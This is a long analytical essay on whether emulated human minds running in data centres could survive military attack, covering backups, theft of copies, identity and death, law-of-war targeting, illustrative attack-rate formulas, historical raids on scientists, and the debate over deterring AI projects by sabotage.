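Empty halls with power and cooling may be a better purchase than idle chips. If chips account for two thirds of a site's cost, an empty hall costs a third as much as a working one. An empty hall is useful after the kind of attack Yandex described, in which the building is out of action but the computers survive. A warehouse of spare chips makes more sense for a government that expects an enemy to destroy both its data centres and the factories that could supply new chips.

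### Every vault is another place to steal from

Extra copies protect against destruction but increase the risk of theft. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of destroying any one vault, a thief has a 1% chance of copying its contents, and the vaults are independent. With two vaults, the chance of losing both is 1% and the chance of at least one theft is 2%. A third vault cuts the chance of losing everything to 0.1% but raises the chance of theft to 3%. With ten vaults, the chance of theft is almost 10% and the added protection is negligible. Two or three well-separated vaults are probably enough, unless one enemy could find and bomb them all.

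An owner that expels an intruder regains its processor time, but the thief keeps any emulation it has copied. The thief can run the copy whenever it has the hardware, and the copy knows everything the original knew when the file was made. Shulman expected the incentive for piracy to be greater than for any software today, because emulated workers would account for so much of what businesses spend. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* also lists illegal copying among the dangers for digital minds.

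Encryption makes a stolen backup useless without the key, but losing the key is as bad as losing the backups. The owner can divide the key among five officials so that any three can restore it. An enemy would have to corrupt three of them to read the files, or kill three to make the files unreadable. This protects stored minds well, but a running mind has to be decrypted, so someone with access to the machines could still copy it.

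### Whether anyone dies

Restoring a destroyed emulation from a backup gives back someone with her character and nearly all her memories. Anders Sandberg suggests in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could have "partial deaths", which do not seem as bad as ordinary ones because the emulation loses only what happened after the last backup.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious AI called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored a week later from a five-month-old backup. He compares this to a video game character returning to a save point, though he thinks the lost months are still something to mourn. If the only backup were from Shriya's childhood, the restored person would be so different that the accident would be much more like death. He concludes that death would become a matter of degree.

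For emulations, the age of a backup must be measured in subjective time. If a bomb destroys 44 minds that run at 5x and are backed up daily, each loses up to five days of experience, or 220 days in total. At 1,000x, each loses up to 1,000 days, or about 120 years in total. It would be odd to call the loss of less than three years a death, but it is a serious injury to each of them.

People who think that a copy is somebody else will count 44 deaths in both cases, followed by the creation of 44 people with false memories of having lived before. According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, the psychiatrist Michael Cerullo instead thinks one identity can branch into several copies, each a true continuation of the original. Philosophers are divided. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds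 an identical one elsewhere, in which slightly more philosophers thought the person survived than thought she died. When philosophers were surveyed again in 2020, about 40% chose death and 35% survival.

A backup also saves nobody unless someone eventually runs it. If an attack leaves the owner with machines for only 600 of its 1,000 researchers, it may restart the most useful 600 and leave the other 400 in storage. Those 400 would feel nothing, and a year's delay might do them little harm. But if the owner never found it worthwhile to restart them, the attack would in effect have killed them, even though every file survived.

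### Shulman's war between two powers

Shulman argues that some emulations would accept losses that no human society would, because emulations can be replaced. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. One is made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but the retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

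Striking first means a 90% chance of death for each of the self-concerned individuals, so the threat of retaliation deters them. The superorganisms delete and replace members every day. Shulman argues that losing nine tenths of their members in a war would be no worse than this, because the victor could soon replace them on new hardware built with "the spoils of war". The threat of retaliation would therefore not deter the superorganisms.

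The argument needs four premises, some of which Shulman leaves unstated:

1. The members care about the group's aims, or about some copy surviving, more than about whether they themselves keep running.
2. Saved states or close copies of the dead survive the retaliation.
3. The victor can rebuild its hardware quickly.
4. No third power takes advantage of its weakness in the meantime.

Shulman offers several reasons why members might think this way. They might agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity (overlapping chains of memory, intention and character) rather than identity. On some versions of that view, being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is like forgetting an evening of drinking. Or they might think of death as a patriotic soldier does. Someone willing to die once for her country might be willing to die a hundred million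 times, provided other copies could take up her projects. Owners could also test emulations for loyalty and copy only the ones that passed.

Parfit's view only partly supports the argument. It explains why an engineer might not mind being replaced by a recent copy of herself, but it gives her much less reason to be content with the survival of a colleague who branched off from the same scan ten subjective years ago and has worked on submarines ever since. Shulman acknowledges that the survey question covered only a person's future self, not such "copy-siblings".

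In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson adds that a group of short-lived copies of one mind would innovate less. Emulations become good at different jobs by adapting to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Letting members specialise makes them better workers, but also makes them harder to replace, and their values may drift apart. Hanson also thinks that selecting for extreme loyalty could reduce mental agility, and in a research laboratory that loss would outweigh the gain in loyalty.

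The hardware is a bigger problem. A victor left with 10% of its hardware would need 3.3 doublings to recover. Shulman expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks, and at three weeks per doubling recovery would take ten weeks. The largest AI sites have recently doubled their capacity every seven months, and at that rate it would take almost two years. Retaliation would also destroy power stations, ports and chip factories, so growth might be slower still. There might be few spoils, because a first strike that completely destroyed the rival would also destroy most of what the victor hoped to seize. By the time the victor recovered, a third country that had stayed out of the war could be far stronger.

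Shulman's argument also leaves out ordinary people. A government with a thousand emulated engineers probably has millions of human citizens without backups, and the threat of retaliation against their cities would deter it as much as it deters governments now. The argument applies to a society consisting almost entirely of emulations, but gives little reason to expect recklessness from the first state to employ a few.

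### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of war, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Similar customary rules bind states that have not joined the protocol, such as Iran, Israel and the United States.

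According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre that runs military AI or processes intelligence clearly meets the first condition. The advantage must be real and not speculative, and in case of doubt the attacker must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck the Amazon sites to find out what role they played in supporting its enemies, but an attacker must establish that role before it attacks. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) says that attacks on data centres may be legally complicated because the sites can serve civilians and armed forces at once. Just Security's analysis does not reach a final verdict on the strikes because no public information shows whether armed forces were using the sites.

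Russia gave a more conventional reason when it hit four Ukrainian data centres in October 2026. Its defence ministry said the aim was to weaken communications and disrupt logistics and the control of troops, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). Emulated engineers designing a radar for the year after next would contribute less directly to the fighting, but a rival could still argue that their laboratory, like a weapons factory, is a military target because of its purpose. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two law professors at the American military academy at West Point, goes further, arguing that exceptionally powerful computers may be targetable for their expected future use even if no army is using them yet. Idle computers held in reserve for emulations could therefore become lawful targets before any emulation ran on them.

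Lawyers disagree about how much backups matter. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), holds that an attacker should judge the military advantage as if no backup existed. The Just Security article argues that striking one of several copies still gives a definite advantage, but a small one that justifies less harm to civilians. The Lieber Institute article suggests that if the same information exists elsewhere, destroying one server may not give enough advantage to make it a lawful target.

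Under the last two views, an emulation workforce's vaults would have more protection than its machines. Destroying one of three identical vaults would achieve almost nothing. The building where the emulations run would be the clearer target, because destroying it would stop research for months however many copies survived. Keeping vaults abroad carries a different legal and political risk. UNIDIR warns that an attacker may feel compelled to strike data centres in neutral countries, which could spread the war.

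### If emulations counted as persons

Current law has no category for a person made of software. It would probably treat an emulation as data, and lawyers disagree about whether data is an object that the laws of war protect. This matters most when an attacker weighs civilian harm, which must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States and Israel treat a building used partly by the military as a single target, and do not count damage to the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that damage should count. Both sides agree that an attacker must count harm to civilians in the building.

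If emulations became persons in law, an American commander would have to count 44 emulated engineers as 44 possible deaths, rather than ignore them as equipment. Their work would not make them lawful targets, because civilians who design weapons generally keep their protection from direct attack. The laboratory could still be a lawful target, as a munitions factory is, but the attacker would have to decide whether destroying it was worth the harm to the engineers. If the emulations were members of the armed forces, the enemy could attack them directly.

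The commander would then need to know whether the engineers have backups and how recent they are. An engineer with a recent backup might lose a few days of memory in the attack, while one with no backup would die. An attacker has to consider only harm it can foresee, and an owner has good reason to keep the number and location of its backup vaults secret.

A rule that counted only irreversible deaths would also reward owners for keeping no backups. An owner could make its laboratory harder to attack lawfully this way, in effect using its own researchers as human shields. The law already requires governments to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control. For emulated civilians, the most obvious precaution would be to keep a recent copy elsewhere, which should be feasible for any government that could afford to run them.

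## Whether the fragility cancels the speed advantage

Even if all four premises of the fragility argument are true, its conclusion may be false, because a workforce that keeps losing machines may still get more research done than its human rivals. A simple model can roughly estimate how many attacks it could survive. Nobody can measure the attack rate for a workforce that doesn't exist, so the model's values are illustrative.

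### If the first attack ends the work

The worst case for the owner is that the first successful attack stops the emulations for good. Let *s* be the speedup, *a* the attack rate (the expected number of successful disabling attacks per year of operation) and *T* the length of the contest in calendar years. If attacks come at random, the chance that none has succeeded by time *T* is e^(−aT), where e is about 2.718. The time a mind can expect to run is then (1 − e^(−aT))/a years, and multiplying by the speedup gives its output:

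expected subjective years per mind = s(1 − e^(−aT)) / a

Suppose one government runs a team of emulations at 100 times human speed in a single building, which its enemies can disable twice a year on average. Another runs its team at 10 times human speed across scattered sites, where an attack stops each emulation once every ten years on average.

| Team | Speedup | Attacks per year | Subjective years per mind after 1 year | After 10 years |
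|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 100x | 2 | 43 | 50 |
| Dispersed | 10x | 0.1 | 9.5 | 63 |

The concentrated team gets far more done in the short term. But it has only a 14% chance of lasting a year, so on average it adds little after that, and the dispersed team overtakes it in total work after just under seven years.

For a project that needs *W* subjective years of work, the chance that a mind finishes before the first attack is e^(−aW/s). A project of twenty subjective years takes the concentrated team ten weeks, and each mind has a 67% chance of finishing. The dispersed team takes two years, and each mind has an 82% chance. A government that needs the result in less than two years therefore has to use the concentrated team and accept the lower chance of finishing.

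The comparison favours the concentrated team because it leaves out cost. Under Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed, one mind at 100x costs as much as ten at 10x. Ten dispersed minds can expect to do 95 subjective years of work together in the first year, more than twice as much as the single fast one. The concentrated team therefore wins short races only when each step of the work depends on the last. If the government can divide the work among many engineers, it should choose the dispersed team, which has the lower attack rate, however short the race is.

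Both teams are far ahead of human researchers, who do one year of work per year if nobody harms them. A workforce running at 5x, about the most that today's machines could manage, has a much smaller lead. Over one year, a rate of about five attacks per year would bring its expected output down to that of the humans. Over ten years, a rate of one attack every two years would be enough, because the humans keep working after the emulations have stopped.

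### If the owner can rebuild

Most owners would rebuild. Let *R* be the replacement time in years, which depends mainly on whether the attack destroyed chips or only power and cooling. A mind runs for 1/a years on average before an attack, does s/a subjective years of work in that time, and then waits *R* years. Dividing the work by the total time gives

average speed = s / (1 + aR)

With two attacks per year of operation and a replacement time of one year, a mind typically runs for six months and then stops for twelve. Its average speed is a third of its normal speed, so 100x becomes 33x and 5x becomes 1.7x.

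The average falls to human speed only when aR = s − 1. If replacement takes a year, that means four attacks per year of operation at 5x and 99 at 100x. These rates count only the time when the site is running, which excludes the year it is closed after each successful attack. In calendar time, about one successful attack a year is enough in either case. However, the enemy must hit the 5x team's site within three months of its reopening, on average, and the 100x team's site within four days.

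A country with plenty of long-range drones could easily attack within three months. Attacking within four days would be hard, though an enemy with missiles ready and a satellite overhead might manage it against a single building whose location it already knew. The owner of the fast team could make this much harder by reopening somewhere else.

The formula also leaves out attacks during repairs. Russia often strikes Ukrainian power equipment again before crews have finished fixing it. If attacks continue at the same rate throughout, and each one forces the owner to start the repairs again, then

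average speed = s × e^(−aR)

With the same two attacks a year and one-year replacement, a 100x speed advantage falls to 14x, and a 5x advantage falls to 0.7x, which is slower than a human. The true speeds probably lie between the results of the two formulas, because a second hit rarely undoes all the repairs. At this attack rate, a 5x workforce would lose most or all of its advantage, while a 100x workforce would still be much faster than humans.

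However, the owner of a 5x workforce can lower that attack rate by scattering the emulations across a continent, with little loss of speed. Slower emulations lose their speed advantage to attacks most easily, but they are also the easiest to disperse. If scattering reduces the attack rate per mind to 0.1 a year, the average speed is 4.5x even with a year's wait after every hit.

The result changes when both sides have emulations. If the two workforces are equally fast, speed gives neither side an advantage, and the side that withstands attacks better gets more done. If each suffers two attacks per year of operation, and one side needs a year to recover while the other needs three months, the side that recovers sooner does twice as much research. The same arithmetic applies when accidents stop the computers. A 2026 report from RAND, an American research institute, similarly argues that a country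 that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later through even a modest advantage in resilience to AI accidents.

### An enemy that chooses its moment

Both formulas treat attacks as random, but an enemy chooses when to strike. Ukraine hit three Yandex data centres within four days. Suppose a team runs at 100x for two peaceful years, and then an enemy disables it for a year, starting on the eve of an invasion. The team's average speed over the three years is 67x, twice what it was under random attacks, but its owner has no emulated researchers during the year when it most needs them. If the invaders bring a new kind of drone, human engineers have to work out how to jam it.

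The enemy can also wait too long to attack. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay about AI, that a country which wins the race before anyone attacks it will be able to block any later attack. This is less certain for emulations, which are no cleverer than the people they copy. A thousand emulations of excellent engineers might design a better interceptor in a month, but the country would still have to manufacture it before the missiles arrived.

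The emulations' finished work survives an attack if it has already been sent out of the data centre. The output formula depends on this, because it counts everything a mind does before the attack. A 100x team that survives for only four months can hand over 33 subjective years of designs per engineer, which human engineers can use for decades. An unfinished design is worth less. If it needs ten more subjective years of work and the emulations never return, one human engineer would need ten years to do what her emulated colleague would have done in five weeks.

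### Designs that somebody still has to build

Mazarr expects many advantages of advanced AI to take years to become tangible, because somebody has to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. The delay makes an attack on emulated researchers less harmful, but it also makes the researchers' speed less valuable.

Suppose human engineers would take eight years to produce a missile: five for design and three for testing and factory construction. Emulations at 100x would finish the design in 18 days and the whole project in a little over three years, only 2.6 times faster than the humans. With two attacks a year, the chance that one interrupts the design is about one in ten. If replacement takes a year, the expected delay is about five weeks. The enemy would do better to bomb the missile factory, which it could do whether humans or emulations had designed the missile.

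The same attacks would do more damage to a 5x team. The missile would take four years without attacks and six if they reduced the team to 1.7x, so the emulations would save two years instead of four.

Software for breaking into enemy networks or guiding existing drones can be used as soon as it is finished. Software projects like these gain the most from the emulations' speed, so they also lose the most when the computers stop.

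### Deterrence and better defences

The attack rate depends on what the attacker fears. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States said in a 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If they are right, the attack rate could be close to zero in peacetime, and the emulations' owner would keep nearly the full speed advantage.

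This protection could disappear suddenly, because once two countries are bombing each other's power stations, bombing a data centre as well adds little to the danger. Deterrence also requires an enemy with something it is unwilling to lose, so it might fail against a society like the one Shulman imagined, which would accept the loss of nine tenths of its members.

The emulations can also work on their own defence. A team running at 100x does more than eight subjective years of work in a month, and could spend that time searching its own software for flaws. If the attack rate is two a year and replacement takes a year, the average speed is 33x. Halving the attack rate raises the average to 50x, and halving the replacement time as well raises it to 67x. Software improvements could take effect within days, but new interceptors and spare transformers have to be made in factories.

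If robots ran those factories, replacement could become much faster. The summary of an interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, suggests that a fully automated economy might copy all its components every few months, or possibly faster. With a replacement time of three months and two attacks a year, a 100x workforce would average 67x. But that replacement time is for an economy with an enormous number of robots. A government with its first thousand emulations would still buy chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

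### The rocket engineers at Peenemünde

The break-even point assumes that nobody attacks the human researchers, but armies have tried to kill scientists. On the night of 17–18 August 1943, 597 British aircraft bombed Peenemünde, the research centre on Germany's Baltic coast where engineers were developing the V-2 missile. The RAF Museum's *Vertical reconnaissance photograph of bomb damage to Peenemunde, August 1943* shows the ruins of the married staff's housing.

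The damage to the housing was intentional. According to Defense Media Network, the first wave of bombers was to hit the living quarters, the second the factory workshops and the third the experimental station. Radar trouble, delays and German night fighters disrupted much of the plan, and only the second wave dropped most of its bombs on target. Many of the first wave's bombs fell on a camp for foreign labourers, who made up most of the dead. Walter Thiel, who led the work on the V-2's engine, died with his family, but Wernher von Braun, the centre's technical director, and most of the senior staff survived. Frederick Ordway and Mitchell Sharpe, in their history *The Rocket Team*, call the scientists' survival perhaps the raid's greatest failure.

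Estimates of the delay differ by a factor of four. Group Captain John Searby, who directed the bombers from the air, wrote in an account held by The National Archives that the raid killed 250 "scientific workers of varying degrees of importance" and delayed the V-weapon programme by six months. Defense Media Network puts the delay to full production at about six weeks. The shorter estimate is more plausible, because Searby was judging his own operation and his figure for the scientists is hard to reconcile with the survival of nearly all the leading ones. The British lost 41 bombers in the raid.

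The Peenemünde raid also made the next attack harder. Within days the German leadership decided to move rocket production underground, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde*. Concentration-camp prisoners dug and worked in the tunnels, and thousands of them died. Germany fired its first V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944, thirteen months after the raid and nearly two years after the missile's first successful test flight. Most of those two years went into making the V-2 reliable and producing it in quantity. Faster designers could have shortened some of this work, but the test launches and the factory work would still have taken months.

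If emulations in one building had designed the V-2, the British could have aimed every bomb at that building. A good hit would have stopped all the designers at once, whereas von Braun's surviving colleagues could carry on with paper and pencils in any usable building. But Walter Thiel, the engine designer killed in the real raid, would have been restored from a backup as soon as there were machines to run him on.

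### Iran's nuclear scientists

In June 2025, Israel came much closer to killing the people it targeted. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* reports that Israel's armed forces named eleven Iranian nuclear scientists they had killed on the first night of the war and afterwards, and that media reports brought the total to almost twenty. The attacks also killed many members of the scientists' families.

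Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said that losing the whole group had set the Iranian programme back "by quite a number of years", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Outside experts expected the killings to set the programme back but not end it, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). One of them was Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who works on nuclear non-proliferation. "The knowledge remains," he said in a story carried by the news agency UNB, adding that the blueprints still existed and that the next generation of PhD students would eventually work it out.

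Nobody has separated the effect of the killings from that of the bombs. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites set the programme back one to two years. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put the setback from the combined strikes at "many years". Zarka represented the government that ordered the killings, so his estimate should be discounted somewhat. Fitzpatrick is probably right that Iran can recover, but a new PhD can't replace somebody with thirty years of experience, and training a replacement could easily take ten years.

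People are easy to disperse. After the first night of bombing, the surviving scientists could sleep in other towns and keep working on laptops or in their heads. But the attacker may find them again. Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber survived a strike on 13 June that killed his teenage son, but another strike killed him eleven days later.

The recovery formula also applies to a human team if *s* is 1 and *R* is the time needed to train a successor. If an enemy kills 2% of the team each year and training takes ten years, the team averages 83% of full strength. The enemy has to find each victim separately, which keeps the attack rate low, but each death leaves the team short a member for a decade.

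One missile can stop a thousand emulations that run on 15 chips each in one building. Killing twenty of a thousand human engineers leaves 980, though some may be too frightened to work. But the emulations can all return within days if their owner has recent backups and can borrow 15,000 chips. If each emulation needed far more chips, one missile would stop far fewer of them, though probably for longer.

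### Disabling any bid for AI dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claim that rivals can and will disable any AI project that threatens to give one country a monopoly of power. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The fragility argument is much the same claim applied to emulations.

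The attacks they describe escalate in stages. A state might start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks that delete code or disable power plants. Physical attacks on data centres and their electricity supply come next. The most severe steps are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The project they fear most is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Those are speedups of 10x and 120x, roughly the speeds of the dispersed and concentrated teams.

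Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can already sabotage advanced AI projects. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off too much heat to go underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The same is true of expensive emulations, but hardly of cheap ones, since a thousand of those would fit in one modest building.

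Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to worry about an intelligence recursion, because its owner might lose control of it. Allies would have less reason to fear, and so to attack, a workforce of emulations, because a copy of a known physicist has human motives and the owner can choose someone trustworthy to scan. Rivals would still fear what the emulations designed.

### Whether a rival would know what to attack

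The first objection to MAIM is that states cannot see each other's progress well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A state that watches only the hardware might miss a breakthrough, or might mistakenly attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

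*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that AI improves in small steps, so a country could approach superintelligence without any single step seeming to justify an attack.

Rivals could estimate an emulated team's output from its hardware more reliably than they could estimate an AI model's abilities, because an emulated engineer is about as able as the person she copies. The 44 compute-intensive emulations that would fill a site like New Carlisle could do at most 220 subjective years of work a year at five times human speed. A spy agency could work this out from satellite images and a good guess about the chips.

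The threshold is also clearer, because a government without a working scan has no emulation workforce, while one with a scan can fill every suitable chip with copies. However, a rival might not hear of the scan until the copies were already at work, and it could not easily tell from outside whether a building ran emulations or ordinary AI. If emulations need few enough resources to be hidden, Arnold's objection applies fully.

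*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that sabotage also depends on the owner's security being strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let foreign states see the project and interfere with it. This balance is easier to achieve if emulations are expensive to run, because few thieves could then use a stolen copy.

### Delaying a project or stopping it

Critics also doubt that attacks would stop an AI project for long. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the owner could rebuild destroyed data centres, move model training elsewhere, or put the hardware underground. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

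Mazarr's objection holds for an emulation workforce scattered over 334 sites of 100 megawatts. It is weaker for one that fills 23 of the largest sites. It fails for a team running at 1,000 times human speed, which would have the greatest speed advantage but give an attacker the fewest targets, because its members have to stay within 20 km of each other to talk.

MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably only delay AI. The essay's author took part in tabletop exercises, in which players act out an AI race, and reports that the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other throughout. Both projects slowed down, but spying, hacking and missile strikes never halted either one. The recovery formula also gives a delay without a halt whenever s/(1 + aR) stays well above 1. Exercises are weak evidence, as the author admits, because their results depend on what the players and organisers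 believe about sabotage.

A delay can still be worth a lot to the attacker. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that attacks, or the threat of them, slow AI development by at least six months. He assumes that the United States leads and China attacks, and multiplies three probabilities: 70% that China expects to lose nearly all its power, 60% that it then acts, and 60% that the United States backs down. If an emulation workforce lost the same six months, each mind would miss two and a half subjective years at 5x speed and fifty at 100x.

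Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to stop a project to be useful. An owner that expects attacks must spend money and time on protection, which slows its research even if nobody attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. This delay is serious for a 1,000x team, but the owner of a 5x team can avoid most of it by dispersing the team instead.

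Some American strategists would accept such costs. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the country's AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race. Mazarr likewise wants to hide, disperse and harden parts of it. Both proposals would reduce *a* and *R* in the formula without changing *s*. For a 5x workforce with two attacks a year and a one-year replacement time, halving both *a* and *R* would raise the average speed from 1.7x to 3.3x, as much as doubling *s* would.

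AI and emulations would be vulnerable at different stages. An AI company trains a large model on a huge cluster for months, after which each copy can run on a few chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, though it leaves open whether a state could keep sabotaging them. Emulations need no such training run, but they have a vulnerable early stage in the first successful scan. An enemy that wrecked the scanning laboratory in time might delay the creation of the workforce by years. Once copies of the scan are in several vaults, attacks on data centres can only delay the work. But if the emulations need a lot of computing power, they will need enormous sites for as long as they run, so the enemy can keep delaying them.

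### How long a rival has to act

MIRI's essay warns that an intelligence recursion might be over before a rival noticed it and decided what to do. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time.

How much work emulations could do before an attack depends on how fast they run. Ukraine struck the first Yandex site 13 days after Russia hit a data centre in Kyiv, and Ukraine already had the drones and was at war. In 13 days, a team running at 5x human speed does about two months of work, a 100x team three and a half years, and a 1,000x team more than 35 years. A rival would have time to respond to emulations at 5x, but at 1,000x it would have to attack before they started work.

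A rival would probably have some warning. With today's chips, simulating the neurons of a single mind at 1,000 times human speed would take about 3 gigawatts, and nobody can build a site of that size in secret or in a few weeks. Better chips would shrink the site and shorten the warning.

Emulated programmers could also shorten it by improving the software they run on. If they could store a mind in a tenth of the memory, and the chips could keep up with the extra arithmetic, ten times as many minds would fit in the same building. The roof and cooling towers would look the same in satellite images, so the rival would underestimate the workforce by a factor of ten.
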